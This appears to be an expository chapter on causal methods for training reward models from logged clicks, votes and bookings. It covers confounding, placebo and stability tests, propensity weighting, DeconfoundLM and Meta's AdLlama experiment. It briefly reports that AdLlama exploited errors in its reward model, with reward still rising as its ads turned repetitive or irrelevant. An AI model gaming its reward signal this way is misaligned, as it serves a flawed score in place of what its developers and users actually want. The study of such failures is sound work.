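The ImplicitRM method divides responses into four groups according to whether the user liked the response and whether the user was inclined to act, meaning to copy a response if it was good. Users copy a response only when both are true. The last column shows how the uncopied responses would divide if users liked 80 per cent of such responses and were inclined to act on 25 per cent.

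| Group | Liked? | Inclined to act? | Copied? | Share of uncopied responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 6% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 75% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 19% |

A naive model treats every uncopied response as disliked. ImplicitRM instead trains one network to estimate the chance that a user likes a response and another to estimate the chance that the user is inclined to act. It uses both estimates to calculate the probability of each group, and in this example it would count an uncopied response as 75 per cent liked. The two networks and the group probabilities improve together over repeated rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct.

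That condition is hard to meet. The log records only the copy rate, here 20 per cent, and the same rate would also result if users liked 25 per cent of the responses and were inclined to act on 80 per cent. Distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the copy rate. The method also assumes that liking and acting are independent once the text is known, and that every copy reflects a genuine preference.

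To test ImplicitRM against known preferences, Wang and colleagues simulated feedback from three public data sets with explicit ratings. They split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, drew at random whether each user acted, and recorded a copy only where the user both liked the response and acted. The test data kept the true ratings. ImplicitRM explained 31 per cent of the variation in true preferences on HelpSteer, compared with 12 per cent for the naive model. The figures were 52 and 15 per cent on UltraFeedback, and 79 and 55 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. ImplicitRM's advantage shrank as more of the liked responses were copied.

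These gains are large, but the simulation was easier than a real log. The chance of a user acting depended on whether they liked the response, and a further adjustment hid or restored copies at random among liked responses. A liked factual answer was therefore as likely to be recorded as copied as a liked conversational reply, so the simulation lacked the difference that motivates the method. The results show that treating silence as dislike hurts performance, but they provide less evidence about logs in which some kinds of text attract much more feedback than others.

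Noise is easier to deal with. Suppose accidental clicks and missed clicks reverse a tenth of all outcomes, whatever the text. A true difference of 0.10 between two wordings then shrinks to 0.08, but the better wording still scores higher, and a larger log gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Errors that depend on the text do not average out. For example, if one style of headline tends to appear next to a button that people press by mistake, it will get extra clicks however large the log is.

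An effect can be unwanted but real, meaning that a randomised experiment would confirm it. For example, raters may prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among chosen responses in preference data, and that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew. If raters choose an answer because it is long, then length causes the outcome, and correcting for confounders will not remove the preference. The trainer has to penalise length directly or change the outcome, for example by asking raters to judge accuracy. But the skew alone does not establish that length is the cause, since difficult questions might attract both long answers and generous raters.

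Predictive accuracy cannot show which explanation is right. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that rely on surface cues that predict the chosen response in their training data. Its remedy is to estimate how each training pair affects performance on a set of test cases, reweight the pairs and retrain. Someone must first decide which cues are unwanted, because the test cases have to encode that decision.

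### Testing for hidden factors

The simplest test is to predict the outcome using only metadata, such as the date, author, location and price. In the listings example, price band predicts a booking rate of 0.50 for cheap properties and 0.195 for luxury ones. The analyst then predicts the text feature from the same metadata, and finds "affordable" in 80 per cent of cheap properties' titles and 10 per cent of luxury ones. A factor that predicts both the outcome and the text feature is a likely confounder, while one that predicts only the outcome does little harm. If adding the text to the metadata barely improves the prediction of bookings, a reward model trained on raw outcomes would learn mostly about the circumstances recorded in the metadata.

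This test should use only metadata fixed before the author wrote the text, so it should exclude page views. It cannot directly detect a factor that is missing from the metadata, but it can give hints. For example, if the day of the week predicts votes, an analyst who asks what changes during the week may find that the log lacks a measure of traffic.

Placebo outcomes can reveal factors that nobody recorded. A placebo outcome, or negative control outcome, is a result that the text could not have affected. If it is still associated with the text feature, something else must connect them. For example, Stack Exchange question scores follow the same weekday pattern as answer scores, even though the day people post answers should not make the questions better. This placebo is imperfect because a good answer might attract visitors who then vote for the question. Counting only the votes a question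 received before the answer appeared would avoid this.

Last season's bookings could serve as the placebo for the listings. Suppose no title contained "affordable" last season, and prices and demand have not changed since. The listings that now have the word would have booked at a rate of 0.467 last season, and the others at 0.255. The word cannot have caused this 0.212 gap, which equals the baseline difference calculated earlier. A platform could detect the gap even if it had never recorded prices.

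*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for a good placebo outcome. The text must not affect it, and it must depend on the same hidden factors as the real outcome. The paper applies this idea to simulated users, which are language models that play people with a given age and sex. In one experiment, each simulated user discussed a book with an assistant that spoke either well or badly of it, and then said how likely they were to read it. Each simulated user also reported traits that such a conversation could not change in a real person, such as race. If the reported traits differ between the two conditions, the model is in effect playing different people in each, and the comparison is confounded.

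They measured the difference with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ × sum over answers z of |P(z | condition 1) − P(z | condition 0)|

which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have no answer in common. The distances were substantial for most of the models tested. Small samples produce a distance above 0 by chance, so an analyst needs to know how large a value chance alone would give.

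The experiment also shows why placebos are hard to choose. For some models, demographic answers barely differed between conditions, even though the estimated effect of the conversation kept changing as the researchers specified more of each user's background. Demographics were too weakly related to the hidden traits that mattered, so the bias looked smaller than it was. Asking whether the user had already heard of the book was a more sensitive test, but the conversation could influence the reply. An analyst with a real log faces the same choice and would benefit from using several placebos.

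A stability test estimates the feature's effect separately for different periods, places or authors. The estimates should agree if the effect is real and the same everywhere. Suppose a second city has the same properties and guests as the first, but its owners put "affordable" in half of all titles regardless of price. The raw gap is −0.025 there and +0.207 in the first city. The word has the same effect on each kind of listing in both cities, so the disagreement means that, in at least one city, listings with and without the word also differ in some other way.

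The estimates can also disagree even when there is no hidden factor. A city with only cheap listings would show an effect of 0 and one with only luxury listings an effect of −0.05, and both estimates would be correct. In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) found that a standard stability test often raised false alarms when the groups of data ("environments") truly differed. They propose a different test, which would work as follows for the listings.

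1. In each city, estimate how the recorded circumstances predict the use of the word.
2. In each city, estimate how the word and the recorded circumstances predict bookings.
3. Check whether the two sets of coefficients vary together across cities more than they would by chance.

If owners' writing habits and guests' responses vary independently between cities, the two sets of coefficients should be unrelated. A hidden factor affects both sets and can make them vary together. In simulations, the test detected hidden confounding more often than the same researchers' earlier method in *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022). It also kept false alarms below 5 per cent when nothing was hidden. But it works best with many environments, and choosing the wrong form for the regressions produces false alarms. A positive result may also mean that habits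 and responses were not independent to begin with, which is a real possibility for listings because owners may copy whatever wording has worked in their city.

### Why passing every test is not proof

Each test can detect only certain hidden factors. Stability tests, for example, work only when something relevant varies. Karlsson and Krijthe show that their method can detect a hidden confounder only if its distribution, or the way texts are assigned, differs between environments. If every city had the same mix of properties and the same writing habits as the listings example, every city would show the same raw gap of 0.207, a stable estimate with the wrong sign.

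A test can also fail to find bias because the sample is too small. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) points out that failing to reject the hypothesis of no serious confounding is not evidence that confounding is small. Suppose a placebo test on 1,000 listings finds a gap of 0.03 with a margin of error of 0.06. The result is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a gap of 0.09, which is larger than the true effect of the word on luxury listings. The paper contrasts this with an equivalence test, in which the analyst first decides how much bias is tolerable, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. This placebo result would fail an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.02. Even a precisely estimated placebo gap near zero limits the bias in the real outcome only if the hidden factors affect both outcomes to a similar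 degree.

Some factors would escape all three tests, however large the log. Imagine that some owners renovate their properties shortly before writing a new title, and that these owners tend to call the property "bright". Renovation raises bookings whatever the title says. If the log does not record renovations and they are unrelated to price, location and season, the metadata don't reveal them. Last season's bookings came before the work, so the placebo test finds no gap. If owners renovate at the same rate everywhere and guests respond in the same way, the estimated effect of "bright" is also stable across cities and years. To learn about the renovations, the analyst would have to ask the owners what they knew when they wrote their titles.

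## Adjusting for the factors a log records

A platform that left prices out of its training data may still have them in another database. Once an analyst joins the two, price is a recorded confounder, and the analyst can adjust for it to separate its effect from that of the wording.

### Two corrections of the listings example

Stratification compares texts only within groups that share the same circumstances, then averages the differences across the groups. With T for the text feature, C for the recorded circumstances and Y for the outcome, the formula is

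effect = sum over c of P(C = c) × (E[Y | T = 1, C = c] − E[Y | T = 0, C = c])

Half of the 1,000 listings are cheap, where "affordable" makes no difference, and half are luxury, where it lowers the booking rate by 0.05. The average effect is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = −0.025, whereas the raw gap was +0.207. The booking rate would be 0.025 lower if the platform put the word in every title than if it put it in none. The earlier figure of −0.006 was the average effect on the 450 listings that already have the word, most of which are cheap.

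Inverse-propensity weighting keeps all the listings together but counts some of them more than others. Each record gets a weight of one over the probability of the title it actually had. Writing e(C) for the propensity of the word, the formula is

effect = (1/n) × sum over i of [T_i Y_i / e(C_i) − (1 − T_i) Y_i / (1 − e(C_i))]

| Listings | Number | Booking rate | Probability of their title | Weight | Weighted number |
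|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, with the word | 400 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Cheap, without it | 100 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 |
| Luxury, with the word | 50 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 10 | 500 |
| Luxury, without it | 450 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 500 |

In the weighted log, the word is equally common in both price bands, as it would be in a randomised experiment. The average booking rate is 0.325 with the word and 0.350 without it, so the difference is again −0.025.

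The two methods agree exactly because there is only one confounder and it has two values. Ten factors with four values each would make over a million groups, nearly all of them empty in a log of this size. The analyst would then have to fit a statistical model of the outcome or the propensity, and either model can be wrong.

Large weights can also let one unusual property change the result. Each luxury listing with the word counts ten times, but if only five luxury owners had used the word, each of their listings would count 100 times. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the confounding.

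A trainer can fit a reward model with the same weights by multiplying each record's prediction error by its weight. A reward model that reads only the titles would then learn an effect of −0.025 for every listing. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, the language model would put the word in 8 per cent of luxury titles instead of 10, and in 76 per cent of cheap titles instead of 80. The second change has no benefit, because the word does no harm in cheap listings. A reward model that also receives the price band can learn the two effects separately, but the language model can use them only if its prompt includes the price.

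Weighting becomes much harder when the feature is the whole text. Causal preference optimisation (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency) weights each text by how much more likely it is under the new model than in the data. If the new model makes each of 20 words twice as likely, the weight is just over a million. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such weighting often gives unstable results.

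Overlap also fails for whole texts, because most sequences of words would never appear. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2024) therefore estimates the effect of a change in style, such as greater formality, which a writer can apply to almost any text.

### Doubly robust estimation and double machine learning

A doubly robust estimate uses both the propensities and a model of the outcome. It takes four steps to estimate what the average booking rate would be if every title had the word.

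1. Using only listings with the word, train a model m(C) to predict the booking rate from the recorded circumstances.
2. Apply that model to all listings, including those without the word, and average the predictions.
3. For each listing that has the word, subtract the prediction from the actual booking rate and divide the error by the propensity.
4. Add up these weighted errors, divide by the total number of listings, and add the result to the average from step 2.

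As a formula,

E[Y(1)] ≈ (1/n) × sum over i of [m(C_i) + T_i (Y_i − m(C_i)) / e(C_i)]

The same steps for listings without the word give E[Y(0)], and the difference is the estimated effect.

Suppose the outcome model ignores price and predicts 0.461 for every title with the word. Cheap listings do 0.039 better than predicted, and luxury listings do 0.311 worse. Correct propensities give the two price bands equal weight, so the correction is the average of 0.039 and −0.311, or −0.136, which brings the estimate to the correct 0.325. If the outcome model is right but the propensities ignore price, the errors average zero within each band and the estimate is still 0.325. If both ignore price, the method returns the raw gap of 0.207.

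Propensity models are rarely exactly right, so the outcome model's quality still matters. Le and colleagues describe the doubly robust version of causal preference optimisation as sensitive to errors in the outcome model.

Machine learning models can handle hundreds of recorded factors, but they usually include a penalty that shrinks each factor's influence to avoid fitting noise. If the penalty shrinks the influence of price, some of the confounding remains. Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced double machine learning in 2018 to reduce this bias, and Loghmani suggests it as one way to correct a log of texts.

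1. Split the log into two halves.
2. On one half, train a model to predict the outcome from the recorded circumstances, and another to predict the text feature from the same circumstances. Neither model reads the title.
3. On the other half, subtract the predictions from the actual values. The remainders, called residuals, are the parts of the outcome and of the wording that the circumstances do not explain.
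4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every record has residuals from models trained on other records.
5. Regress the outcome residuals on the text residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

effect = sum of (text residual × outcome residual) / sum of (text residual)²

Splitting the log matters because a flexible model can partly memorise the records it was trained on, including their noise. Using two models helps because the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. If each model misses a tenth of price's influence, only about a hundredth of the confounding remains.

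In the listings example, a luxury listing with the word has a text residual of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and an outcome residual of 0.15 − 0.195 = −0.045. The slope over all 1,000 listings is −0.018, not −0.025, because the regression gives more weight to groups in which the word is harder to predict. The cheap band therefore counts for 64 per cent of the result instead of 50. This weighting matters only when the word's effect differs between bands. In that case, the analyst can estimate a separate slope for each band, or keep the sample splitting and replace the final regression with the doubly robust formula.

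None of these methods corrects for a factor that the log omits, such as the unrecorded renovations behind the word "bright". Analysts have studied whether the recorded factors are enough in practice by comparing adjusted estimates with the results of 663 advertising experiments.

### Which variables to adjust for

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse, as in the earlier examples of page views and featured listings. Le and colleagues likewise advise leaving out any variable that came after the text.

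| Variable | Example | Adjust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Price | Yes | Removes its contribution |
| Cause of the outcome only | Unexpected concert nearby | Optional | Reduces noise |
| Cause of the text only | Title suggestion picked at random | No | Discards useful variation |
| Consequence of the text | Page views | No | Hides part of the effect |
| Collider | Whether the platform featured the listing | No | Creates a false association |
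| Near-copy of the text feature | A "budget" tag on the listing | Usually not | Leaves little to compare |

Suppose the word lowers luxury bookings only by discouraging people from opening the page. Among listings with the same price and the same number of page views, the word then makes no difference to bookings. An analyst who adjusts for both gets an effect of 0 instead of −0.025.

In the earlier example of a collider, the platform featured listings with a catchy title, beautiful photographs, or both. Suppose half of listings have beautiful photographs, regardless of title, and that the photographs raise the booking rate by 0.10. Among featured listings, half of those with catchy titles have beautiful photographs, but all of those without catchy titles do. Comparing only featured listings therefore makes the effect of a catchy title on the booking rate look 0.05 lower than it is.

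Adjusting for a random title suggestion does harm in a less obvious way. The suggestion leads some owners to use the word for a reason unrelated to their property. Adjusting for it removes that variation, so the comparison depends more on the owners' other reasons, including hidden ones, and any hidden bias grows.

Near-copies are a particular risk with text. If 98 per cent of owners who write "affordable" also select a "budget" tag, only one of the 50 luxury listings with the word lacks the tag, and the estimate for untagged luxury listings depends on that one property. A description written at the same time as the title can cause the same problem, because "affordable" in the description can predict the title almost perfectly in a propensity model. But leaving out the near-copy is not always safe. If guests filter their searches by the "budget" tag, the tag itself brings bookings, and an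 analyst who ignores it will attribute them to the word. Separating the two effects requires listings that have the word or the tag but not both.

The rule about timing needs care when people write in several rounds. Zhang and colleagues study writers who edit a language model's suggestions. The writer edits a first suggestion, l1, into a text, a1. The model responds with a second suggestion, l2, which the writer edits into a2. The second suggestion is a consequence of the first edit but a confounder for the second, so neither adjusting for it in the usual way nor ignoring it is right. The g-formula solves this by averaging over the suggestions that would follow from the first edit:

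E[Y(a1, a2)] = sum over l1 and l2 of E[Y | a1, a2, l1, l2] × P(l1) × P(l2 | a1, l1)

Zhang and colleagues think it is often reasonable to assume that the suggestions and earlier edits are the only confounders. But a skilled writer may make different edits and also improve the text in other ways, and a log of suggestions and edits doesn't directly record skill.

### Subtracting the confounder before training

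Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, corrects the outcomes before training begins. It assumes that an outcome is a sum of separate parts:

Y = g(text and other features) + h(confounders) + noise

1. Estimate h, the contribution of the confounders.
2. Subtract it from every recorded outcome.
3. Train the reward model on what remains, and use its scores to train the language model.

Among listings without the word, being cheap adds 0.30 to the booking rate. Subtracting 0.30 from every cheap listing leaves an average of 0.194 for titles with the word and 0.200 for titles without it. The difference, −0.006, is the word's average effect on the listings that have it. The word matters only for luxury properties, so the example does not quite fit the assumed sum. A reward model without the price band would still greatly understate the loss to a luxury owner. Loghmani acknowledges assuming that the parts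 are separate and that there are no unrecorded confounders.

Other methods, such as ODIN, are designed to make the reward independent of nuisance factors like response length. Loghmani argues that this is too restrictive for business data, where a factor such as price does influence the outcome.

Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM on sports headlines with invented performance scores, so that the true effect of the wording was known. The headlines came from MIND, a public collection of news articles, and each one's score was

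score = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

Sentiment measures how positive the headline is. Popularity, the confounder, represents public interest in the story. In the "orthogonal" case, popularity depends on the region of the team in the headline, with 1 point for the West Coast, 2 for the central region and 3 for the East Coast, plus some randomness. The "entangled" case also subtracts 10.5 times the sentiment, on the assumption that sad events attract more readers.

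The language model was again SmolLM2-Instruct. It first learned to imitate 20,000 headlines. Loghmani used another 10,000 to train each reward model and 10,000 more for reinforcement learning. Each version then wrote headlines for 3,000 other articles. The results below are averages over five training runs, except for imitation.

| Training signal | Sentiment, orthogonal | East Coast mentions, orthogonal | Sentiment, entangled | East Coast mentions, entangled |
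|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.476 | 613 | 0.476 | 613 |
| Raw score | 0.727 | 1,190 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Raw score, popularity in the prompt | 0.802 | 544 | 0.494 | 845 |
| Raw score, popularity in the final layer | 0.822 | 499 | 0.521 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 531 | 0.850 | 490 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 466 | 0.881 | 466 |

In the orthogonal case, training on raw scores made headlines more positive but also nearly doubled the mentions of East Coast teams. Including popularity in the reward model removed most of this problem. DeconfoundLM's advantage over the simpler corrections is small compared with the standard errors, which are 0.021 for DeconfoundLM and 0.040 for the version with popularity in the final layer.

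In the entangled case, only DeconfoundLM made headlines much more positive. Loghmani's abstract for the later conference version reports that DeconfoundLM's objective score under entangled confounding was over 16 per cent higher than those of ODIN and other baselines.

Substituting the formula for popularity into the score helps explain the entangled result:

score = sentiment + 0.1 × (region − 10.5 × sentiment) + noise = −0.05 × sentiment + 0.1 × region + noise

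Positive headlines therefore have slightly lower raw scores, so training on raw scores does not reward a model for writing them. Subtracting 0.1 × popularity leaves sentiment plus noise in both cases, so DeconfoundLM performs about equally well in each.

In principle, a reward model with popularity as an input could also have learned the right answer. But popularity in the entangled case is almost a copy of sentiment with the sign reversed. Once the region and popularity are known, the remaining variation in sentiment has a standard deviation below 0.07, less than that of the noise in the score. The reward model had to learn from this small remainder in only one pass through 10,000 headlines. The correlation between its scores and sentiment was −0.31 with popularity in the prompt and −0.36 with popularity in the final layer, compared with 0.80 for DeconfoundLM.

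DeconfoundLM therefore depends on a good estimate of popularity's coefficient of 0.1. A simple regression of score on popularity would not provide one. If sentiment accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in popularity, that regression would give a coefficient of about 0.014. Subtracting 0.014 times popularity from the score would leave sentiment with a coefficient of 0.10 instead of 1. Loghmani avoided this by using an instrument, a source of variation in popularity unrelated to the rest of the score, but the paper does not identify it.

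Whether the analyst should subtract popularity at all depends on what drives it. Subtraction is correct if events drive both popularity and sentiment, as when a serious injury attracts readers and also leads editors to write a sad headline. A more cheerful headline would not change the event, and the true effect of sentiment is +1. But if gloomy wording itself attracts readers, popularity is a consequence of the text, and the total effect of sentiment is −0.05. DeconfoundLM raised sentiment from 0.476 to 0.850, which would increase the score by 0.37 if events drive popularity, but lower it by about 0.02 if wording does.

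The equations and the simulated data are the same in both cases, so good performance in the simulation cannot show which is true of a real news site. Loghmani's evaluation counts higher sentiment as success, which assumes that events are responsible. The same question applies to mentions of teams. An article's subject normally determines which team appears in the headline, but if naming a famous team attracts extra readers to the same article, some of that effect comes from the wording.

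### Comparing texts written for the same item

Pairing can remove the influence of factors that nobody recorded. If one property runs under two titles at the same time, its price, location and photographs contribute equally to both outcomes. Under the same assumption of separate parts, the difference is

Y1 − Y2 = g(text 1) − g(text 2) + noise

The confounders' contribution, h, cancels, so no one has to estimate it. Even the effect of an unrecorded renovation cancels, as long as both titles ran after it was finished.

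Meta used this approach to train AdLlama, the advertising model described by Jiang and colleagues. The team selected English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters, each with at least 2,000 views on Facebook, from the records of the tool that runs several texts for one ad. These texts gave about 7 million pairs of ad versions that differed only in the main text.

The pairwise reward model did better than the pointwise one, which scored each text separately, probably because it compared texts from the same ad. An ad's image, audience and industry all affect clicks, and restaurant ads have very different click rates from property ads. A pointwise model can therefore reduce its error a great deal by identifying the kind of ad, even if it learns little about which of two similar texts is better. The pairwise model can't reduce its error this way. Even so, it chose the right text in only about 57 per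 cent of new pairs.

AdLlama started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat that had learned to imitate curated ads. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning to maximise

reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model) − α × (length in tokens)

The length penalty countered a tendency to write overly long ads. Even so, the reward kept rising after the text started becoming repetitive or irrelevant, a sign that the model was exploiting errors in the reward model. The team therefore chose an earlier version of AdLlama, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human judgments.

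Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to receive text suggestions from either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. Click rates were 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the gain could be very small or quite large.

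This is strong evidence that logged pairs can improve a language model in ordinary use. It does not show that the pairs were free of confounding, because the comparison was with a model that had learned nothing from click rates, and even a somewhat biased reward model could improve on that. Better wording may also not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more text variations, while the number of ads stayed about the same. More variations per ad gave Meta's delivery system more options, which could have raised click rates even if the average text was no better.

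### What pairing leaves open

Pairing adjusts only for factors the two texts share. Two answers to the same question can be posted at different times, as in the Monday experiment, and the earlier one has longer to collect votes.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains pairs of Reddit comments on the same post. According to its Hugging Face page, it includes a pair only if the preferred comment was posted later and still received a higher score. This rule excludes pairs in which the preferred comment was posted first and might have scored higher because more people had seen it.

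However, the rule makes the preferred comment the later one in every pair. Suppose earlier and later comments are equally good, but the earlier one wins 60 per cent of the time. The rule discards those pairs and keeps the 40 per cent in which the later comment wins. A phrase such as "as others have said" appears mostly in later comments, so a reward model could learn to favour it. The rule helps prevent visibility from explaining individual wins, but it creates a new association between lateness and preference. Comparing comments posted within a few minutes of each other would reduce both problems but would discard many pairs.

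Le and colleagues used the same dataset to test causal direct preference optimisation, a version of DPO that adjusts for recorded confounders. They treated the subreddit (the Reddit community) as the confounder. Its influence on the overall level of votes is the same for both comments in a pair, so pairing already removes that part. But communities can also differ in which comments they prefer. The method aims to average these preferences over communities:

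P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = sum over u of P(y1 preferred to y2 | x, u) × P(u)

Here x is the post and u is the community. In training, the method adds the names of randomly drawn communities to each post and averages the DPO loss over them.

This does not carry out the adjustment in the formula. The label on a pair records what readers in its own community preferred, but the algorithm trains on that label with whichever community name it draws. The drawn name is unrelated to the label, so the best a model can do is ignore the name and learn the original, unadjusted preference. A correct version would train on each pair with its actual community, then average the predictions over communities.

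The reported gains also need another explanation. On the Reddit data, the method ranked 64.5 per cent of test pairs correctly with the smallest model, compared with 58.6 per cent for ordinary DPO. Every accuracy in the results is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the test set had only 256 pairs. If so, the difference is 15 pairs and could be partly chance. The varied prompts might also have reduced overfitting. The test labels came from the same dataset, so greater accuracy would not show that the model had become less confounded.

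### When each text reaches different people

Online advertising has a further problem called divergent delivery, in which a platform's algorithm shows competing ads to different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that this can change the size of a measured difference and even its sign.

Suppose an ad has two texts, A and B, and half its audience clicks ads often while the other half clicks occasionally. Both groups are more likely to click B, but the algorithm shows A mostly to frequent clickers and B mostly to occasional ones.

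| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate among frequent clickers | 10% | 11% |
| Click rate among occasional clickers | 2% | 3% |
| Share of views from frequent clickers | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded click rate | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Click rate if shown equally to both groups | 6% | 7% |

The log would mark A as preferred, even though an advertiser who used only B for the whole audience would get more clicks.

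Braun and Schwartz documented divergent delivery in a recruitment campaign with the City of Detroit in 2018. Over three weeks, Facebook showed 14 ads to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2 per cent of those shown ads for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4 per cent of those shown ads for a patrol officer with a man in the foreground. An analyst could correct this imbalance by weighting, because Facebook reports gender. But the algorithm uses much more information than Facebook reveals to advertisers, so audiences balanced on gender and age could still differ in other ways.

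In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) used Meta's own records to analyse 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared campaigns. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. The team compared the campaigns' audiences on 14 characteristics, such as age and device, and on the 72 numbers Meta uses to summarise each person for ad targeting. They measured the gaps by the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A common threshold for a meaningful difference is 0.2, equivalent to audiences that are 45 and 55 per cent female. On this measure, the Detroit gap would be only about 0.1.

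| Tests | Number | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads compared with no ad | 3,204 | 0.16% |
| All comparisons between campaigns | 181,890 | 22% |
| Same settings, aiming for sales or similar actions | Not stated | 14.4% |
| Same settings, aiming for awareness | 612 | 5.07% |

Many of the 181,890 tests compared campaigns with different budgets or target audiences, which explains part of the imbalance. The last two rows cover tests with the same goal, audience, budget and bidding in both campaigns. Imbalance remained greater when the algorithm was set to find people likely to buy something than when it was set to reach many people.

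The imbalance almost disappeared under much stricter settings, with awareness as the goal, a single still image in each campaign and about one view per person. Only three of the original tests met these conditions, so Burtch and colleagues found 17 more from the previous two years. They also found no evidence of imbalance in a purpose-built test of five ads, which had over 1.8 million views and ran only in the Facebook news feed. They still caution that no settings can guarantee equal audiences.

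Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is useful to advertisers, who want to know how a campaign will perform with Meta's targeting. That is reasonable when the advertiser will run the same campaigns with the same targeting, but less so for a reward model, which has to score new texts that may compete with different alternatives. In the example above, A did better because it reached most of the frequent clickers, and two new texts written in A's style could not both reach most of them.

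These findings make it doubtful that AdLlama's pairs isolate the effect of the wording, although Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in click rates to the text. In the tests that Burtch and colleagues studied, Meta at least decided by chance which campaign each person could see. The tool that supplied AdLlama's pairs was designed to optimise delivery as well as test texts. MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization* describes a system that shows whichever combination of texts it expects to do best. Social Media Today likens the tool to a later Facebook option that chooses the text each person is likely to respond to. Neither Burtch and colleagues' figures nor the AdLlama test measures how much the audiences differed within AdLlama's pairs, so the size of the resulting bias is unknown.

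An organisation that runs its own delivery system can prepare for this problem by recording, for each view, the information the algorithm used and the probability that it would show each text. Those probabilities are the propensities, so an analyst can use them to weight the views without guessing why one person saw A and another saw B. Overlap still requires the algorithm to give every text some chance of reaching each kind of person.

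## Separating a wording from the rest of the text

Price and audience are facts outside the text, so an analyst who has recorded them can adjust for them as separate variables. Other confounders appear only in the text. Neubrander and colleagues discuss product reviews, where the aim is to measure how words such as "loved" and "hated" affect whether a reader buys the product. Product category is a confounder here because books and films may sell at different rates and also attract different shares of positive reviews. If the log has no column for category, the analyst has to get it from the same sentences that contain "loved" and "hated".

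To illustrate how large the bias can be, suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common and that positive words raise the purchase rate by 5 percentage points for both kinds of product.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase rate for books | 35% | 30% |
| Purchase rate for films | 15% | 10% |
| Share of reviews that are about books | 80% | 20% |
| Average purchase rate | 31% | 14% |

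The raw gap is 17 points. The words account for 5 of them, and the other 12 arise because positive reviews are mostly about books.

### Why random assignment of texts is not enough

Suppose the shop shows each reader a review picked at random. The readers of positive and negative reviews are now alike, but positive reviews are still mostly about books, so the gap in the experiment would also be 17 points.

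That figure correctly measures what happens when readers see a typical positive review instead of a typical negative one. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call this the natural effect, and distinguish it from the isolated effect of the feature alone. If Z is everything else in the text that matters, and Z1 and Z0 are the forms it usually takes with and without the feature, then

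natural effect = E[Y(1, Z1) − Y(0, Z0)]

isolated effect = E[Y(1, Z) − Y(0, Z)]

A shop that chooses among existing reviews needs to know only the natural effect. If a language model rewrote a film review to include "loved", the change would produce only the isolated effect, because the product would still be a film.

The same problem arises in real experiments. Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer showed 1,886 voters randomly chosen biographies of political candidates and asked them to rate each candidate from 0 to 100. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) use these data to estimate the effect of military experience. They point out that biographies that mention military experience can also differ from the others in education, family and length, so a simple comparison could be biased even though the biographies were assigned at random.

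### When a representation reveals the feature

To adjust for the rest of a review, analysts often use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. Reviews of books have similar embeddings, so adjusting for the embedding should adjust for the product category without anyone labelling it. But "loved" and "hated" also affect the embedding. If an analyst can tell from the embedding which word a review contains, the propensity is close to 0 or 1 and overlap fails. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which the analyst adjusts for the whole text, so the propensity is always exactly 0 or 1.

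Neubrander and colleagues call this the confounder trap. A richer representation captures more of the confounding but leaves fewer comparable texts. In the example, overlap holds for the product category, since a fifth of book reviews are negative and a fifth of film reviews are positive, but the representation removes that overlap.

They also prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let e be the propensity given the representation, and let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the feature from it. For any α between 0 and 0.5,

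share of texts with α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α is at most R / α

For a text in that range, even the best guess about the feature is wrong with probability at least α. If a share s of all texts falls in the range, those texts contribute at least s × α to the error rate, so s × α cannot exceed R.

Suppose the error rate R is 0.02 and α is 0.1. Then at most 20 per cent of texts have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. For the rest, nearly all texts with similar representations have the feature or nearly all lack it. A classifier given only the product category would misclassify a fifth of the reviews, so an error rate of 2 per cent suggests that the representation contains the sentiment words themselves.

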